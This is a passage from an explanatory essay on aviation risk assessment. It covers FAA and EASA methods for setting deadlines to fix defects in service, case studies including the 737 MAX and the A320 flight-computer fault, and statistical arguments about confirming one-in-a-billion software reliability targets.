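The engineer starts with the reported problem, such as a cracked part or a short circuit, and lists the events that would have to follow for it to end in an accident. This causal chain must end in an actual outcome, such as a runway overrun or an uncontrolled crash, not a category such as "catastrophic". Each step has a conditional probability, the chance that it happens given the step before. The engineer stops at the first outcome whose death rate is known from past accidents, since that rate already includes the effects of whatever tends to happen afterwards.

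For defects that strike at a constant rate, the expected number of deaths is

deaths = F × U × N × T × CP × FIR × EO

- F is how often the problem occurs per flight hour.
- U is the number of hours each aircraft flies per day.
- N is the number of aircraft, and T is the number of days.
- CP is the chance that the problem leads to the accident, found by multiplying the steps of the chain.
- FIR, the fatal injury ratio, is the share of the people on board who die in such an accident, on average.
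- EO is the number of people on board.

The FAA calls this fleet risk. It also calculates individual risk, F × CP × FIR, which is the chance per flight hour that a given passenger is killed. The FAA needs both because fleet risk depends on how much flying remains. A dangerous defect in twenty old aircraft may be expected to kill few people before the aircraft retire, even though the risk to each passenger is unacceptable.

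Engineers usually calculate F by dividing the number of occurrences by the hours flown, T. If there have been none, the FAA suggests 0.693/T, the rate that gives an even chance of no occurrences in that time. The 95% upper confidence bound, 3/T, is more than four times higher. The FAA wants best estimates and warns against deliberately cautious inputs, because they can make a problem look more dangerous than it is and draw engineers away from worse ones. An analyst trying to show that a design meets a certification target would have good reason to use the higher figure.

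Metal fatigue needs a different calculation, since old parts crack more often than new ones. The engineer fits a Weibull distribution, in which the share of parts that have failed by age t is

F(t) = 1 − e^(−(t/η)^β)

Here η is the age by which 63% have failed, and β sets how steeply the risk grows with age. The handbook suggests a β of 4 for aluminium structure and 2.2 for high-strength steel. Doubling an aircraft's age then multiplies its rate of cracking by 8 for aluminium and 2.3 for steel. The engineer multiplies the expected number of failures by the chance that nobody finds the crack in time. The FAA says this chance is usually very small, because mechanics have historically found almost all fatigue cracks before an accident.

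### What counts as too much risk

The draft handbook gives these guideline values for aircraft that carry 150 people or more:

| Calculated risk | Guideline | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths over the fleet's remaining life, with no mandatory fix | 3 | Above this, probably a safety issue |
| Individual risk, with no mandatory fix | 10⁻⁷ per flight hour | Above this, probably a safety issue |
| Deaths while airlines carry out the fix | 3, or 1 if a catastrophic accident has already happened on a passenger airline flight | Sets the longest time for the fix |
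| Individual risk while airlines carry out the fix | 10⁻⁶ per flight hour | Consider urgent action |
| Individual risk while airlines carry out the fix | 10⁻⁵ per flight hour | No commercial passenger flights |

For smaller aircraft, the FAA weights each accident by the share of occupants killed, and the guideline is 0.02 weighted accidents instead of three deaths. The two guidelines are equivalent for an aircraft carrying 150 people, since 0.02 × 150 = 3. The FAA describes all these values as guidance for a board that may depart from them. It also describes the limits on risk during a fix as maximums and expects airlines to finish the fix as soon as reasonably practical.

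In an invented example, a fleet of 600 aircraft of one type will fly for another 25 years, with each aircraft carrying 180 people and flying eight hours a day. An actuator that moves a control surface has jammed six times in 12 million flight hours. An engineer judges that one jam in 20 would happen close to the ground, and that the crew would fail to recover from one in ten of those. In the handbook's own example, 68% of the occupants die in an uncontrolled crash.

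- The jam rate is 6 ÷ 12 million, or 5 × 10⁻⁷ per flight hour.
- The fleet will fly 600 × 8 × 365 × 25 hours, about 44 million, and should have about 22 more jams.
- The chance that a jam causes a crash is 1/20 × 1/10, or 0.005, so about 0.11 crashes are expected.
- The expected number of deaths is 0.11 × 0.68 × 180, or about 13.

Thirteen is well above the guideline of three, so the board would probably order a fix. Individual risk is 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, about a sixtieth of its guideline, but the fleet will fly so many hours that the defect is still worth correcting.

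The expected crash rate is 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. The FAA could have accepted that figure at certification as "about" one in a billion, but in service it leads to a mandatory fix. The guideline of three deaths corresponds to a crash rate of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour for this fleet. For a fleet of 20 such aircraft with ten years left, it corresponds to about 4 × 10⁻⁸, which is forty times the certification limit. Whether a type is above or below the guideline is therefore poor evidence of whether it met its target.

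The same formula gives the deadline. The defect is expected to kill 0.0015 people a day, so the expected total reaches the ordinary limit of three deaths after about 2,040 days, or five and a half years. Suppose the manufacturer needs a year to make new parts and airlines then have two years to fit them. If the airlines work at a steady pace, the average aircraft flies with the defect for two years, which gives 1.07 expected deaths and is within the limit. If the defect had already caused a fatal airline crash, the limit would be one death and the plan would be slightly too slow.

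The jam rate is based on only six events, but this hardly affects the decision, because the 95% confidence interval for the rate gives between five and 29 expected deaths, all above the guideline. The assumption about how often crews fail to recover has far more effect. If one crew in 100 failed, the expected number of deaths would be 1.3, and the defect would not count as a safety issue on the basis of fleet risk. Six jams are too few to show which failure rate is right.

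The FAA asks engineers to check an analysis by applying it to past service. In this example, the analysis predicts 0.03 crashes in the first 12 million hours, which fits the record of no crashes. But that record would also be likely if the crew failure rate were one in two, because the analysis would then predict only 0.15 crashes. For fatigue problems, the handbook suggests that an analysis is probably too pessimistic if it predicts more than 0.5 accidents and none has happened. Even if a prediction of 0.5 accidents were correct, there would be a 61% chance of no accidents, so this test will sometimes lead engineers to relax estimates that were right.

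### Three ways to set a deadline

The FAA uses an older method for engines. In 1991 an industry association asked a working group to develop it, and the group analysed ten years of engine events. The FAA published the method as guidance in 2003 and has drafted a revision, *Continued Airworthiness Assessment Methodologies of Powerplant and Auxiliary Power Unit Installations*. An engineer estimates how many more failures of a given kind to expect, then multiplies that number by a hazard ratio, the share of past failures of that kind that led to serious harm. The working group calculated these ratios from events pooled across many aircraft types, because few single types have had enough engine bursts to calculate one from their own record.

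The engine method counts events by severity rather than counting deaths. While a fix is under way, the expected number of events across the fleet should not exceed 1 at hazard level 3 or above, or 0.1 at level 4 or above, the more severe grade. The corresponding limits per flight are 4 × 10⁻⁵ and 4 × 10⁻⁶. If the fleet would exceed a limit within 60 days, the FAA considers immediate action. In the long run, the chance of a level 4 event should fall back to 10⁻⁹ per flight. The aim is to restore the level of safety intended at certification, so the engine method, unlike TARAM, stays linked to the original target.

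EASA's guidance on defects in service sets a deadline for each aircraft from the estimated crash rate. It starts from a total rate of 10⁻⁷ catastrophes per flight hour due to airworthiness problems. Over a life of 60,000 hours, that gives each aircraft a 0.6% chance of being lost. EASA allots a quarter of this to periods when a known defect is waiting for correction, and assumes ten such periods in an aircraft's life:

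10⁻⁷ × 60,000 × ¼ ÷ 10 = 1.5 × 10⁻⁴

The permitted flying time is 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ divided by the crash rate. At a rate of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, an aircraft may fly on average for another 1,500 hours, or about six months. At 10⁻⁵ it may fly for another 15 hours, which is enough to return to base.

The next table applies the three rules to the example aircraft, but with more dangerous defects. It counts every crash as a level 4 event and uses the engine method without its restriction to engines and related equipment.

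| Crash rate from the defect, per flight hour | Aircraft in the fleet | TARAM (3 deaths) | FAA engine method (0.1 events) | EASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | 600 | 51 days | 208 days | 188 days |
| 10⁻⁷ | 60 | 510 days | 2,083 days | 188 days |
| 10⁻⁶ | 600 | 5 days | 21 days | 19 days |

Each figure is the average time that an aircraft may fly with the defect, so the last aircraft to be fixed could fly with it for about twice as long. Both FAA methods allow a fleet one-tenth the size ten times as long, until a limit on individual risk applies. Under EASA's table, fleet size makes no difference, so passengers have the same protection on rare and common types. EASA's rule and the engine method agree for 600 aircraft only because 600 × 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ happens to be close to 0.1.

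All three rules use the fleet record to estimate a rate for one known problem. They differ in how much harm regulators will tolerate while the problem lasts, which flight data cannot determine.

Regulators sometimes have to act before they can calculate anything. The FAA's example is a crash in which a thrust reverser, which redirects an engine's thrust to slow the aircraft on the ground, deployed in flight. At first, nobody knew why it had deployed or why the pilots had lost control. Airlines could still lock the reversers shut, and the FAA considers such practical steps worth taking while investigators look for the cause.

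### Weaknesses in the estimates

The National Academies judged the basic structure of TARAM reasonable but found gaps in the data, the treatment of uncertainty and the modelling. The data come from manufacturers and airlines, and the National Academies found no agreements requiring them to supply what an analysis needs, or to supply it promptly. A US database that combines 104 sources lacks worldwide operating data, and requests for its data can take months. The FAA had only one recognised TARAM expert left after the engineer who developed the method retired.

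Under the FAA's guidance, analysts compared a single best estimate with the guideline. The National Academies pointed out that when the range of plausible values straddles the guideline, the analysis cannot support a clear decision. In such cases, they suggested collecting more data or giving more weight to other considerations, such as safety margins and backup systems. In practice, analysts sometimes varied one input at a time and showed the review board the result, but this can miss the combined effect of several uncertain inputs.

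The most serious modelling problem is dependence between failures. Engineers build the causal chain from scratch, often from judgement, although the manufacturer has already drawn fault trees for certification. The National Academies recommended connecting the two, which would show where one component supports several systems in the chain. They also found that TARAM has no quantitative model of common-cause failure. Nuclear regulators estimate such failures with specific models and data, while the FAA's Seattle office considers a condition unsafe, whatever its calculated risk, if a foreseeable common cause could be catastrophic. This safeguard is sensible, but it covers only causes that somebody has foreseen. TARAM also had no proper way to estimate the reliability of pilots and mechanics.

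The committee also found no guidance on adding up the risks from different defects on the same type. Each analysis covers one problem, so an aircraft with ten defects, each slightly below the guideline, could have a total risk that no one has calculated. The FAA also had no documented process for independent review of the analyses. According to the National Academies, comparing the results with operating experience is usually impossible because the type is too new or the condition too rare.

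In spring 2025 the FAA published the draft handbook and policy statement for comment. Dickstein's *FAA Publishes Risk Assessment Guidance for Public Comment*, a notice for makers of aircraft parts, asked members for their views by 18 April. The posted copies are marked as drafts and have blank issue dates, so the 2011 versions apparently still apply.

The draft addresses some of the criticism. It recommends repeating the calculation with high and low inputs where uncertainty is large, the outcome is severe, or the result exceeds two-thirds of the guideline. Analysts must state their confidence in each value. The guideline of one death after a first catastrophic accident does not appear in the 2011 table that the National Academies reproduced. However, the FAA still compares a best estimate with the guideline. It also gives no general method for failures with a common cause, and tells engineers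 to consider asking a specialist office when probabilities are not independent.

An example in the draft also shows why independent review would help. It analyses an electrical fault in an entertainment system and lists 400 days as the time for the fleet to reach the limit, but the handbook's own formula gives about 4,800 days. The example also gives two figures for the chance that a burnt-through case starts an uncontrollable fire: one in 20 in the text and one in four on the worksheet.

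### Keeping the original assessment up to date

Continued airworthiness work tends to deal with one defect at a time. In a 2006 report, the NTSB called for a broader programme that would reassess the risks of safety-critical systems throughout an aircraft's life, using service history and new knowledge, and apply the results to decisions about design, operation and maintenance. It saw a particular need for this in new versions of older designs. It also found that the FAA did not preserve the results of certification assessments well enough for such reassessment. The four crashes that led to the report caused 60% of US airline deaths between 1994 and 2001.

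Sixteen years later, the National Academies were still concerned about how far certification assessments had become separated from safety work in service. SAE International's *Safety Assessment of Transport Airplanes in Commercial Service* (2026), revised in August, is voluntary industry guidance that describes one set of methods for assessing aircraft already in use. A manufacturer that follows them can discover that a certification assumption was wrong. But the FAA does not need to find such an error to decide on a directive, and the draft handbook discourages its engineers from using TARAM to look for one.

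Engineers have a practical reason to estimate in-service risk separately from the certification analysis. Certification analyses often contain cautious assumptions, group failures differently, and cover different exposure times, so an engineer who reused their figures might get the present risk wrong. The drawback is that when a component fails ten times more often than the certification assessment predicted, the same mistaken reasoning may have affected other calculations, and an analysis of one defect will not reveal those errors.

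### The 737 MAX after its first crash

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing 189 people. The aircraft's MCAS software had repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor was giving false readings. On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive that told pilots how to respond. Its engineers then used TARAM to estimate that, without a software change, there would be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of a fleet that would grow to some 4,800 aircraft. The estimate, which a US House committee made public a year later, assumed that one crew in 100 would fail to cope with the fault.

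Fifteen predicted crashes are far beyond any guideline, and the FAA agreed that Boeing had to change the software, but it let the aircraft keep flying in the meantime. A rough calculation suggests why this could look acceptable. If each aircraft served for 30 years, 15 crashes mean about one per 9,600 aircraft-years. The fleet then had about 300 aircraft, so the expected number of crashes was 0.03 a year. With 180 people on board and the 68% death rate from the earlier example, that is about four deaths a year, so the limit of three deaths would have allowed roughly nine months for the repair. Most of the 15 crashes were expected much later, when the fleet would be much larger.

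On 10 March 2019, 132 days after the first crash, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed for the same reason and killed 157 people. The FAA had estimated the chance of a crash in that period at about 1%. By then, 737 MAXs had accumulated roughly 250 years of service between them and had crashed twice, a rate of one crash per 125 years of service. Even allowing for the small sample, the low end of the 95% range for the crash rate is nine times the rate the FAA estimated.

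The assumption about crews was the weakest input. On the evening before the Lion Air crash, another crew had met the same fault on the same aircraft and recovered, so when the FAA made its estimate, the record showed two encounters and one crash. Under the draft handbook, engineers should assume that a defect that has caused an accident will do so again at the demonstrated rate unless circumstances indicate otherwise. The FAA evidently thought its new instructions had changed the circumstances. They probably did help, but nothing in the fleet record supported an improvement from one failure in two to one in 100, and the Ethiopian crew lost control despite having the instructions.

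On the same figures, the new guideline of one death after a first catastrophic accident would have allowed only about three months to act, forcing a decision on grounding shortly before the second crash. A realistic estimate of how crews would cope would have forced that decision in November. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX on 13 March, after most other regulators had done so.

### The A320 flight-control computer

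On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down without any command from its pilots. It diverted to Tampa, where several people went to hospital. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in one of the flight-control computers when it was running a recent version of its software. On 28 November, EASA issued an emergency airworthiness directive covering about 6,000 aircraft. It required airlines to replace or modify the computer before the next flight, except for a few flights without passengers to reach a maintenance site.

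A rate estimated from one event is very uncertain. Suppose that each of the 6,000 aircraft had flown 1,000 hours with the software, and that one such upset in ten would end in a crash. The best estimate of the crash rate is then about 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour, and EASA's table would allow about 9,000 hours, or about three years, before a repair. TARAM would allow about a month because so many aircraft were flying, but neither calculation would lead to a repair before the next flight.

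EASA had reasons to act that such a calculation leaves out. In the worst case, the elevators could have moved sharply enough to overload the airframe. The rate was also unlikely to be constant, since it depended on the Sun. Because every aircraft with the software had the same weakness, a single solar storm could have affected many of them on the same day. The repair was also easy on most aircraft, since mechanics only had to reload the previous version of the software, which took two or three hours. Airbus said that by 1 December fewer than 100 aircraft were still waiting for the repair.

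Nobody can show that the directive prevented an accident. It was still a reasonable decision, because it caused a weekend of disruption and the alternative was to wait for a better estimate from the fleet record. The FAA reasoned similarly in 2013, when it grounded the Boeing 787 after two battery failures. Both decisions relied on a known mechanism and a severe possible outcome, and very little on statistics.

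### The MD-11 engine mount

Engineers can also misjudge a warning in a fleet's record. On 4 November 2025 the left engine of a UPS MD-11 freighter came off during take-off from Louisville, together with the pylon that attached it to the wing. The aircraft crashed beyond the runway, killing its three crew members and 12 people on the ground. NTSB investigators found fatigue cracks in the pylon's rear mount, and the outer ring of the bearing inside the mount had broken all the way round.

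In a January 2026 update, the NTSB reported that Boeing had written to MD-11 operators in February 2011 about four earlier failures of the ring, on three aircraft. Boeing said that a failure would not endanger the flight and recommended that mechanics check the bearing during a visual inspection every five years. Operators did not have to follow the letter. Mechanics had last visually inspected this aircraft's rear mount in October 2021. A more detailed inspection of the cracked part was not due until 29,200 cycles, and the aircraft had completed 21,043.

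In TARAM's terms, the fleet record gave a failure rate for the ring, but the more important number was the conditional probability that a broken ring would lead to the loss of an engine. Boeing had in effect set this probability at zero, which made the calculated risk zero whatever the failure rate. Four failures without an accident are weak evidence for a probability of zero. If the true chance were one in six, four harmless failures in a row would happen about half the time. At 95% confidence, the chance could have been as high as 53%. Boeing must have relied mainly on its understanding of how the mount carried loads once the ring had broken.

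The FAA's draft engine guidance now includes advice on estimating the chance of a severe outcome when none has occurred. An engineer applying this advice to the four failures would have had to assume some chance of losing an engine. Whether the result would have led to a directive depends on how many rings were breaking unnoticed, which the reports could not show.

On 8 November, four days after the crash, the FAA prohibited MD-11s from flying until operators had inspected them and corrected any faults. A week later it extended the order to the older DC-10, which has a similar pylon.

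## The statistical case that a one-in-a-billion target cannot be confirmed

Engineers could have estimated a failure rate for the MD-11's bearing rings because some had already broken, but the certification target concerns failures that should never happen. Two 1993 papers argued that no feasible amount of testing or flying can confirm such a target, especially for failures caused by design mistakes. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli at NASA, calculated how long the tests would have to run. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, by Littlewood and Strigini, also looked for other evidence that could make up for the limits of testing, and found none strong enough.

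Both papers concentrate on software, which does not wear out. A fault in a program is present from the first day, and the same inputs and internal state always produce the same result. But the inputs depend on the weather, the crew and other equipment, so failures come at unpredictable times and the program has a failure rate, as a pump does. Schäbe and Braband (2015), in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, set out the conditions for this reasoning to hold: faults must be rare, the environment must trigger them at random, and the way people use the system must stay the same.

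The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, did not meet the last condition. One of its software faults appeared only if the operator typed an unusual sequence of keys within eight seconds, which took practice. The fault had been there all along, but the chance of triggering it would have risen as operators got faster.

### How long the tests would take

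By the 3/T rule, showing a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour takes three billion failure-free hours. One aircraft flying nonstop would need about 340,000 years to log that many. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need a century, and airlines would have retired the design by then.

Butler and Finelli's calculation allows for failures during the test. Their example is a system allowed a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure on a ten-hour flight, or one failure per 10 billion hours on average. If engineers ran 10,000 copies continuously, they would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure. Stopping the test there would make it nearly useless, since a system ten times less reliable would still pass about 60% of the time. Waiting for three failures reduces that system's chance of passing to about 1%, but takes an average of 342 years. Butler and Finelli added that cost rarely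 allows more than ten copies.

Running a program faster than real time helps only if its inputs normally arrive slowly. A system that receives one input a day and needs a tenth of a second to process it could complete the equivalent test in 1.3 years. A flight-control computer receives ten or more inputs a second, so little time can be saved. By the time Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), computers had become fast enough for very long simulated tests. The main doubts then are whether the simulation is trustworthy and whether the program that marks each answer right or wrong makes mistakes.

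Correcting faults as they appear has diminishing returns. In one set of test data from a command and control system, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testers find the frequent faults first, so each later repair improves reliability less. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to data from six experimental programs and extrapolated it to the target. Finding just the last fault that had to be removed to meet the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. Each repair may also introduce a new fault, so engineers need a long period of failure-free testing after the last repair.

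### An even chance of lasting as long again

The 3/T rule gives an upper bound on the failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini calculated something more directly useful, the probability that a system with no failures so far will continue without one. They used Bayesian inference, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate in advance, called the prior, and updates it using the record. They started with a flat prior, which gives every rate λ equal weight, to represent an observer who knows nothing about the rate beforehand.

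- At rate λ, the chance of t hours without a failure is e^(−λt).
- With a flat prior, the updated probability of each rate is proportional to that chance. Scaling it so that the total is 1 gives t × e^(−λt).
- The chance of surviving another s hours is the average of e^(−λs) over all rates, weighted by their updated probabilities:

∫₀^∞ e^(−λs) × t e^(−λt) dλ = t ÷ (t + s)

If s equals t, the result is one half. An aircraft type that has flown 100 million hours without a certain failure therefore has an even chance of flying another 100 million without it, and a 1 in 11 chance of flying another billion. It would need to have already flown a billion hours without the failure to have an even chance of flying another billion without it.

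Littlewood and Strigini conceded that a flat prior is unrealistic because it makes a rate between one and two failures an hour as likely as a rate between zero and one, which no engineer would believe of an airliner. They therefore considered an observer who already had some confidence in the software. In their example, for this observer to put the chance of a million failure-free hours at 50% after a 1,000-hour test, the observer must have put it at 46% before the test. The test added only four percentage points.

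A good development method might justify so strong a prior. If a method has succeeded in all n earlier projects, and the observer knew nothing about it beforehand, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After ten successes, the chance of failure is still 1 in 12. In practice the evidence is weaker, because new software is never quite like the old and few developers have established that their earlier products were ultra-reliable. Combining a good method with a failure-free test helps, but not by the several orders of magnitude that aviation needs.

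Littlewood and Strigini objected that nobody can know in advance that a product will be reliable enough to meet the target. They thought the target itself was reasonable, because even at 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one failure of a given critical system in 30 years, and an aircraft has many such systems. They also thought the target might be reachable, since some products with complex software have proved extremely reliable in very wide use.

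Aviation leaves software out of the calculation because methods for estimating the probability of remaining errors did not give results reliable enough for certification, according to DO-178B, the industry's guidance on aircraft software. Littlewood and Strigini found this unconvincing, because if a risk analysis requires 10⁻⁹ of a system, that requirement applies whatever causes the failure. *Design for Validation* reports that Britain's regulator certified the A320 although its head of avionics, Brian Perry, admitted that it could not fully verify the aircraft's software.

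The level of reliability that anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and the evidence. A small program with a simple task allows stronger claims than an air traffic control network. Some readers took the 1993 paper to set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, but Littlewood and Strigini rejected that reading in 2011.

### Why design faults cannot be measured part by part

Engineers reach 10⁻⁹ for hardware by measuring how often each part fails and multiplying the probabilities. This works tolerably for parts that wear out, because two pumps with separate power supplies wear out at different times, and because testers can run hundreds of pumps, or overload them, to learn how long they last. But two computers running the same program share any fault in it, and the same input can trigger that fault in both at once. Overloading the computers doesn't help testers find such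 faults, because rare combinations of ordinary inputs trigger most of them.

One possible remedy is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and take a majority vote of the outputs. Butler and Finelli considered a system of three versions, each of which fails once in a million runs. If the versions fail independently, at least two of them fail together about three times in a trillion runs, which at one run a second is about 10⁻⁸ per hour. Without independence, the rate could be anywhere between zero and 10⁻² per hour.

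Experiments had already shown that separately written programs can fail in ways that are not independent. Knight and Leveson tested 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs. Multiple versions failed together on the same input far more often than independence predicts. Programmers make similar mistakes, and some inputs are hard for everyone. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, and that each version fails on a tenth of the hard ones and on none of the others. Each version then fails once in 1,000 inputs. Independence predicts that two given versions will fail together once in a million inputs, but they do so once in 10,000, even if the teams never spoke to each other.

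Engineers could measure the overlap directly only by testing for as long as the original target requires. If single versions fail at 10⁻⁴ per hour and joint failures occur at 10⁻⁵ per hour, a year of continuous testing has a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. An engineer who concluded from that result that the versions were independent would calculate a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, more than 300 times too low. The same problem applies to any formula for dependence between versions, because testers can check the formula only where failures are common enough to count.

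### Stating only what the assessor knows

Critics of Bayesian methods often object that assessors can choose a prior to get the answer they want. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced a partial remedy from the sceptics' own field, which later papers call conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states a few beliefs that evidence can support, then calculates the least favourable prior consistent with them.

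Even a small doubt about a safety claim can dominate the estimated risk. Strigini (2025) described an assessor who is 90% sure that a mishap has a probability of 10⁻⁷ per mission, and who assumes 10⁻² if that claim is wrong. The weighted average is about 10⁻³, ten thousand times the claimed figure. He suggested that safety analysts also state a weaker fallback claim. If the assessor could be certain of 10⁻⁴ even if the main claim is wrong, the average would fall to about 10⁻⁵.

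In the version that Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, describe, the assessor first names a goal, ε, that the developers aimed for, and a confidence, θ, that they met it. The assessor also names the looser limit, b, that the system must satisfy. The least favourable prior places all of θ exactly at ε, so that good systems are only just good enough. It places all the remaining doubt just above b, so that bad systems are only just too bad and have the best chance of producing a clean record. Written for T failure-free hours, the confidence that the rate is no higher than b is then at least

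θe^(−εT) ÷ [θe^(−εT) + (1 − θ)e^(−bT)]

An assessor who is 90% sure that a failure rate is no higher than 10⁻⁹ needs 83 million failure-free hours to become 95% sure that it is no higher than 10⁻⁸. That is about 24 years for 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,500 hours a year. The 3/T rule gives 300 million hours for T = 10⁻⁸. If the assessor is only 50% sure at the start, the requirement rises to 327 million hours, so the prior no longer reduces the flying needed.

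If the assessor wants to confirm the 10⁻⁹ goal itself, b equals ε and the two exponentials cancel. The confidence stays at 90% however long the fleet flies, because the worst case is a rate just above the goal, which cannot be distinguished from the goal using any flight record. An assessor who starts out 90% sure of a stricter goal, 10⁻¹⁰, needs 830 million failure-free hours to become 95% sure of 10⁻⁹, but 90% confidence in 10⁻¹⁰ is harder to justify than 90% confidence in 10⁻⁹.

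### Flights that are not independent

All these formulas assume that flights fail independently of one another. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) drops that assumption. Failures may cluster because difficult conditions last for a while, or because one error corrupts the software's memory and leads to more. The paper's model has two unknowns, the chance x that a run fails and the chance λ that a failure is followed by another failure. Runs are independent if λ equals x, and failures cluster if λ is larger.

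A failure-free record is much less informative when failures cluster. If software fails on 1% of runs and the runs are independent, the chance of 1,000 successes in a row is about 1 in 23,000. If the overall failure rate is still 1% but nine in ten failures are immediately followed by another, the chance is 36%, because the failures come in bursts with long gaps between them. Salako and Zhao concluded that assuming independence can make an assessment "extremely optimistic".

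With this doubt included, more testing can reduce confidence. A short run without failures makes a low failure rate more likely. A very long one is also consistent with failures that are common but tightly clustered, and an assessor who started with too little confidence must give that explanation more weight as the run grows. A few scattered failures can sometimes leave the assessor more confident than none, because they are evidence against clustering. Testing is therefore worth starting only if the assessor already has a certain level of confidence.

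This is a worst case within the assessor's stated beliefs. A large airline fleet is less exposed to it than a single machine in a laboratory, because its aircraft fly at the same time in different weather with different crews. But they still share some conditions. The 2025 fault in the A320 flight-control computers appeared under intense solar radiation, so any number of flight hours under a quiet Sun would have been weak evidence of how the computers would behave in a solar storm.

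Salako and Muhammad (2025) also extended the method in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. An assessor can divide the possible failure probabilities into any number of ranges and give each a probability. They derived an explicit formula for the lowest chance that a system with any number of past successes and failures will handle the next m demands. As the ranges become finer, the result approaches that of ordinary Bayesian inference. The formula assumes independent demands, and they warn that small departures from independence can matter a great deal. They also stress that a prior that is cautious for one claim need not be cautious for another.

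### Software that may have no faults

Littlewood and Strigini, two of the leading sceptics, worked with Rushby on the best-known reply to their own argument, *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014). The paper tries to explain why more critical software has to meet more certification objectives. DO-178C, the successor to DO-178B, has 71 objectives for the most critical software and 26 for Level D, the least critical level the paper lists. Meeting the extra objectives seldom uncovers faults, and if it did, certifiers would distrust the whole project. The paper proposes that the extra work raises confidence that the software has no dangerous faults at all.

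Let p be the probability that the software has no such fault, and q the chance that it fails on any one flight if it does have one. The chance of surviving n flights is then

p + (1 − p) × (1 − q)ⁿ

The second term shrinks as flights accumulate, but the first does not. If p is 0.99, there is at least a 99% chance that the fleet never suffers the failure, whether it makes a thousand flights or a billion. This fits the qualitative requirement that an extremely improbable failure should not occur in the life of the fleet, without anyone having to measure a rate of 10⁻⁹. Rushby and colleagues called this argument the first scientific explanation of how software certification works.

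It leaves open where 0.99 comes from. They proposed asking certifiers how many of 100 approved systems would ever fail because of a given kind of mistake, or counting the systems in service that had never failed that way. They acknowledged weaknesses in both. By the (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2) rule, a development process would need 98 fault-free products in a row to justify 99% confidence that the next is fault-free, and a clean service record does not prove that a product is fault-free. An aircraft with ten such systems, each 99% likely to be fault-free, has only a 90% chance that all ten are.

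The probability p must also cover mistakes in the requirements, because a program can do exactly what its designers specified and still be dangerous. Formal proof cannot detect such mistakes, because it only shows mathematically that a program matches its specification. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting data on how often "proved" properties turned out to be false. Without such data, p remains a judgement. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX as a case in which the judgement before service was badly wrong.

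### Letting the fleet grow in steps

An aircraft type makes perhaps 1,000 test flights before certification, while a successful type may make 100 million to a billion flights in service. Rushby and colleagues argued that on the first day a regulator needs only enough confidence for the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. Six months without a failure then support confidence in the next six, when the fleet is larger. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, turned this idea into a method for introducing any new type of system while keeping the risk at each stage acceptable.

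The table uses the 2025 formula for an assessor who is 90% or 99% sure that the system has no dangerous fault. It gives the highest possible chance of at least one failure in the next stage if there has been none so far.

| Length of the next stage, compared with all flying so far | 90% sure of no fault | 99% sure of no fault |
|---|---|---|
| One-tenth | 0.4% | 0.04% |
| Equal | 2.6% | 0.25% |
| Ten times | 7.3% | 0.7% |
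| Unlimited | 10% | 1% |

Under the flat prior, the chance of failure in a stage as long as all previous operation was 50%. Here it is at most 2.6%. The risks of successive stages cannot add up to more than 10%, because the assessor is 90% sure that there is no fault.

The worst-case risk depends most on the initial judgement at the start, when there is least evidence. If 20 new aircraft each make four flights a day, they fly about 15 times as much in six months as in the tests. The worst-case risk for that period is about 8%, barely below the 10% with no test flights at all. Ordinary production also increases flying too quickly for the method. If a manufacturer delivers aircraft at a steady pace, total flying grows with the square of time, so the fleet flies three times as much in its second year as in its first. To keep any stage from exceeding all earlier flying, a regulator would have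 to hold back deliveries in the first years.

The method also assumes that later flights resemble earlier ones. A small fleet may fly only a few routes in mild climates, so its record is weaker evidence about aircraft that later fly in deserts or the Arctic. Someone must notice and report every relevant failure, including those that a crew overcame without harm. Regulators must be willing to stop, since a single failure from a design fault proves that the system was not fault-free and makes the table useless. Confidence then has to come from the repair and from whatever part of the old record still applies to the changed system.

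Under such a policy, the Lion Air crash in October 2018 would have removed the grounds for adding more 737 MAXs until Boeing changed the software.

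## The case that confidence rests on long service with little-changed designs

A clean service record supports confidence only in the design that was flown, and manufacturers rarely leave a design unchanged. They fit new engines, lengthen the fuselage, rewrite software and eventually develop a new type. If every change reset the count of flight hours to zero, no airliner would build up a record long enough to support a claim about its rarest failures. Yet airliners are extremely safe. John Downer, who studies science and technology at the University of Bristol, thinks the industry achieved this by changing designs slowly and learning from each failure, so that most of what engineers learned from one aircraft still applied to the next.

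### Downer's explanation of airliner safety

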